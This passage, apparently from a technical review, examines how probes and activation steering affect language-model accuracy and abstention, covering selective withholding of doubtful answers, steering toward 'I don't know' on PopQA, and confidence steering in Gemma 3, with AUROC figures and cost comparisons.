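If p, the chance that a single sample gives the answer, is 0.1%, a thousand samples will include the answer 63% of the time. That falls to 10% if p is 0.01%, and the program would then need about ten thousand samples to reach 63%.

Adding the correct answer by hand isn't a usable method, because someone has to know it already. A search engine or a database could supply candidates instead. Multiple-choice prompts already include the correct answer, which is a major advantage of using the probe's choice directly on those questions.

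Even when the samples included a correct answer, as they did for about 44% of the questions, the probe picked a correct one just over half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers it missed may have been guesses rather than answers the model knew.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A program can use the probe to withhold a doubtful answer even when it can't find a better one. It scores the finished answer and returns it only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, but should raise the accuracy of the remaining answers.

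Liu trained a probe for this purpose on correct and incorrect solutions. On the medical test questions, answering only the 60% with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, from 66.8% to 72.3%. The accuracy of the withheld answers follows from these figures:

(66.8 − 0.6 × 72.3) / 0.4 = 58.6%

The program therefore held back about 211 wrong answers, half of all the wrong ones, but also about 298 right ones. If a right answer is worth 1, a withheld one 0 and a wrong one −c, withholding this group raises the total score only when c is greater than 0.586/0.414, or about 1.4. In medicine c may well be that high, provided someone else can answer the withheld questions. The program could also take ten samples for those questions and vote, which would raise the average to five runs per question.

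At 70% coverage, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, slightly more than at 60%. About 74% of the additional tenth of answers withheld at 60% must have been correct, so withholding them lowered accuracy slightly. The probe apparently identifies a group of doubtful answers but hardly distinguishes among the rest.

The next table compares the AUROC of Liu's probe with that of other signals for telling right answers from wrong ones.

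| Signal | AUROC | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five other measures from a single run | 0.569 | No extra runs |
| Probe | 0.610 | Labelled solutions for training |
| Confidence stated by the model in words | 0.635 | A changed prompt and 5.7 points of accuracy |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.804 | Ten runs |

The probe ranked answers significantly better than the best of the five other measures (p = 0.009), but its score of 0.610 is closer to chance than to reliable detection. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 0.577 to 0.642, so the model's stated confidence may not be better than the probe. Asking the model to state its confidence also changed its answers, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. Liu gives the figure for agreement among samples alongside results from the training questions, where the probe scored 0.716, so the table may overstate the probe's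 lead.

Liu attributes the probe's drop from 0.716 to 0.610 mainly to temperature. The training solutions were sampled at temperature 0.8 and the test solutions at 0.1, and the directions that separate right from wrong solutions at these two temperatures have a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Anyone using such a probe should therefore train it on answers generated with the settings they will use in practice.

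### Steering a model toward "I don't know"

Steering can also increase abstention, without specifying any answer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 trivia questions from PopQA, with prompts that allowed "I don't know". For each question, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token, and five sampled answers. They then sorted the wrong answers:

- An error is reachable if at least one of the five samples is correct.
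- It is uncertain if no sample is correct and at most two repeat the wrong answer.
- It is confident if no sample is correct and at least four repeat the wrong answer.

The steering direction was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer and questions with at least one. The models had abstained on most of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction mainly separates questions they decline from questions they answer correctly. The table compares the effect of adding this direction with the effect of adding a random direction that has the same side effect on unrelated text.

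| Effect of steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention on uncertain errors, in points | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| The same, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Abstention on confident errors, in points | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Abstention on correct answers, in points | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Reachable errors that became correct | 11% of 71 | 3% of 33 | 3% of 35 |
| The same, random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

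In Gemma, steering replaced roughly 70 of the 904 uncertain and confident errors with abstentions and lost 5 of 644 correct answers. This was a good trade-off, but more than nine in ten of those errors remained.

Most of the remaining ones were confident errors, which users are least likely to notice. A majority vote has the same weakness, because a wrong answer wins if the model keeps repeating it.

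Steering rarely led to the correct answer, even where the model could produce it. The percentages correspond to about eight questions in Llama and one each in Qwen and Gemma, compared with four, two and three for the random direction. Sadeghi and Becker interpret these changes as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, rather than retrieval of a fact. The number of reachable errors is probably too low, since five samples have a 77% chance of missing an answer that the model gives 5% of the time. Even so, these results show no sign that steering toward "unknown" helps a model find what it knows.

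For this concept, the probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, where it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 28 and 18 points. In Llama it was clearly weaker, raising abstention by 32 points compared with 44 for the mean difference.

When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that the probe flagged, they set the threshold to flag about 10% of correctly answered questions. Withholding every flagged answer would lose all of those correct answers. Steering lost only 2% of the correct answers in Llama and less than 1% in the other two models, because many of the flagged correct answers did not change. However, withholding would remove every flagged error, while steering removes only the errors it manages to change.

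The probe isn't clearly the best signal for deciding when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker required selective steering to keep at least 80% of the abstentions that steering every answer adds on uncertain errors, while losing at most half as many correct answers. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, while the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and needs no training, met it only in Llama.

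### Steering the model's confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, moved the abstention rate over a much wider range. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built their steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The vector was the mean difference between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which its preference was slight.

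Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Subtracting the vector at full strength raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. Steering therefore gave good control over whether the model answered, but changed the accuracy of its answers much less.

| Steering | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions |
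|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 33.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Highest confidence | 93.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Raising the steering from its lowest to its highest setting made the model answer an additional 59.5% of the questions, and about half of those answers were right. Steering toward low confidence therefore withheld right and wrong answers in nearly equal numbers. This may be because the hidden states contain little information about which answers are right. A linear probe at the token just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, slightly below the 0.62 of the model's output probabilities.

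Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and conclude that confidence causes the model's decision to abstain. But Gemma abstains exactly when the fifth option, to abstain, has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same as the change in behaviour. The steering vector could also contain a preference for or against the fifth option that is unrelated to confidence. In this format, adding a constant to that option's score could produce the same range of abstention rates.

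Another alternative is to instruct the model when to abstain, though this can be unreliable. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with the same prompt Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

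### When steering could still be worthwhile

Steering has a clearer purpose when the prompt contains no options and the model rarely or never samples the correct answer. The probe then has nothing to choose or rank, but steering could in principle make the correct answer more likely. Gekhman and colleagues leave open how to get a model to generate such answers. KAPPA's small gain on written TruthfulQA answers is weak evidence that steering can do it. Lucchetti and Guha's success with type predictions, also without listed options, is more encouraging, but they had versions of the same programs that the model had handled correctly.

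Steering also makes sense when computation is limited. With four options and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, KAPPA adds about 50,000 multiplications per token at each layer it changes, compared with about eight billion for the model itself. Ten samples of a long solution take almost ten times as much computation as one, though running them in parallel saves time.

For this purpose, steering should be compared with other methods that need only one run, such as better prompts. None of the ten prompts Liu tried on the medical questions reliably raised accuracy. The best gain was 0.6 points, and asking the model to criticise and revise its solution lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%. Liu's trained adapter, which calculates a separate change for each hidden state, gained 2.8 points in a single run, while a vote over three samples gained about 4. If the adapter's gain holds up in further tests,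 it would provide much of the benefit of voting with about a third of the computation.

Steering can also be combined with the other procedures. For example, a program could steer the model, score the finished answer with a probe and withhold it if the score is low. The probe would have to be trained on steered answers, because steering changes the hidden states it uses.
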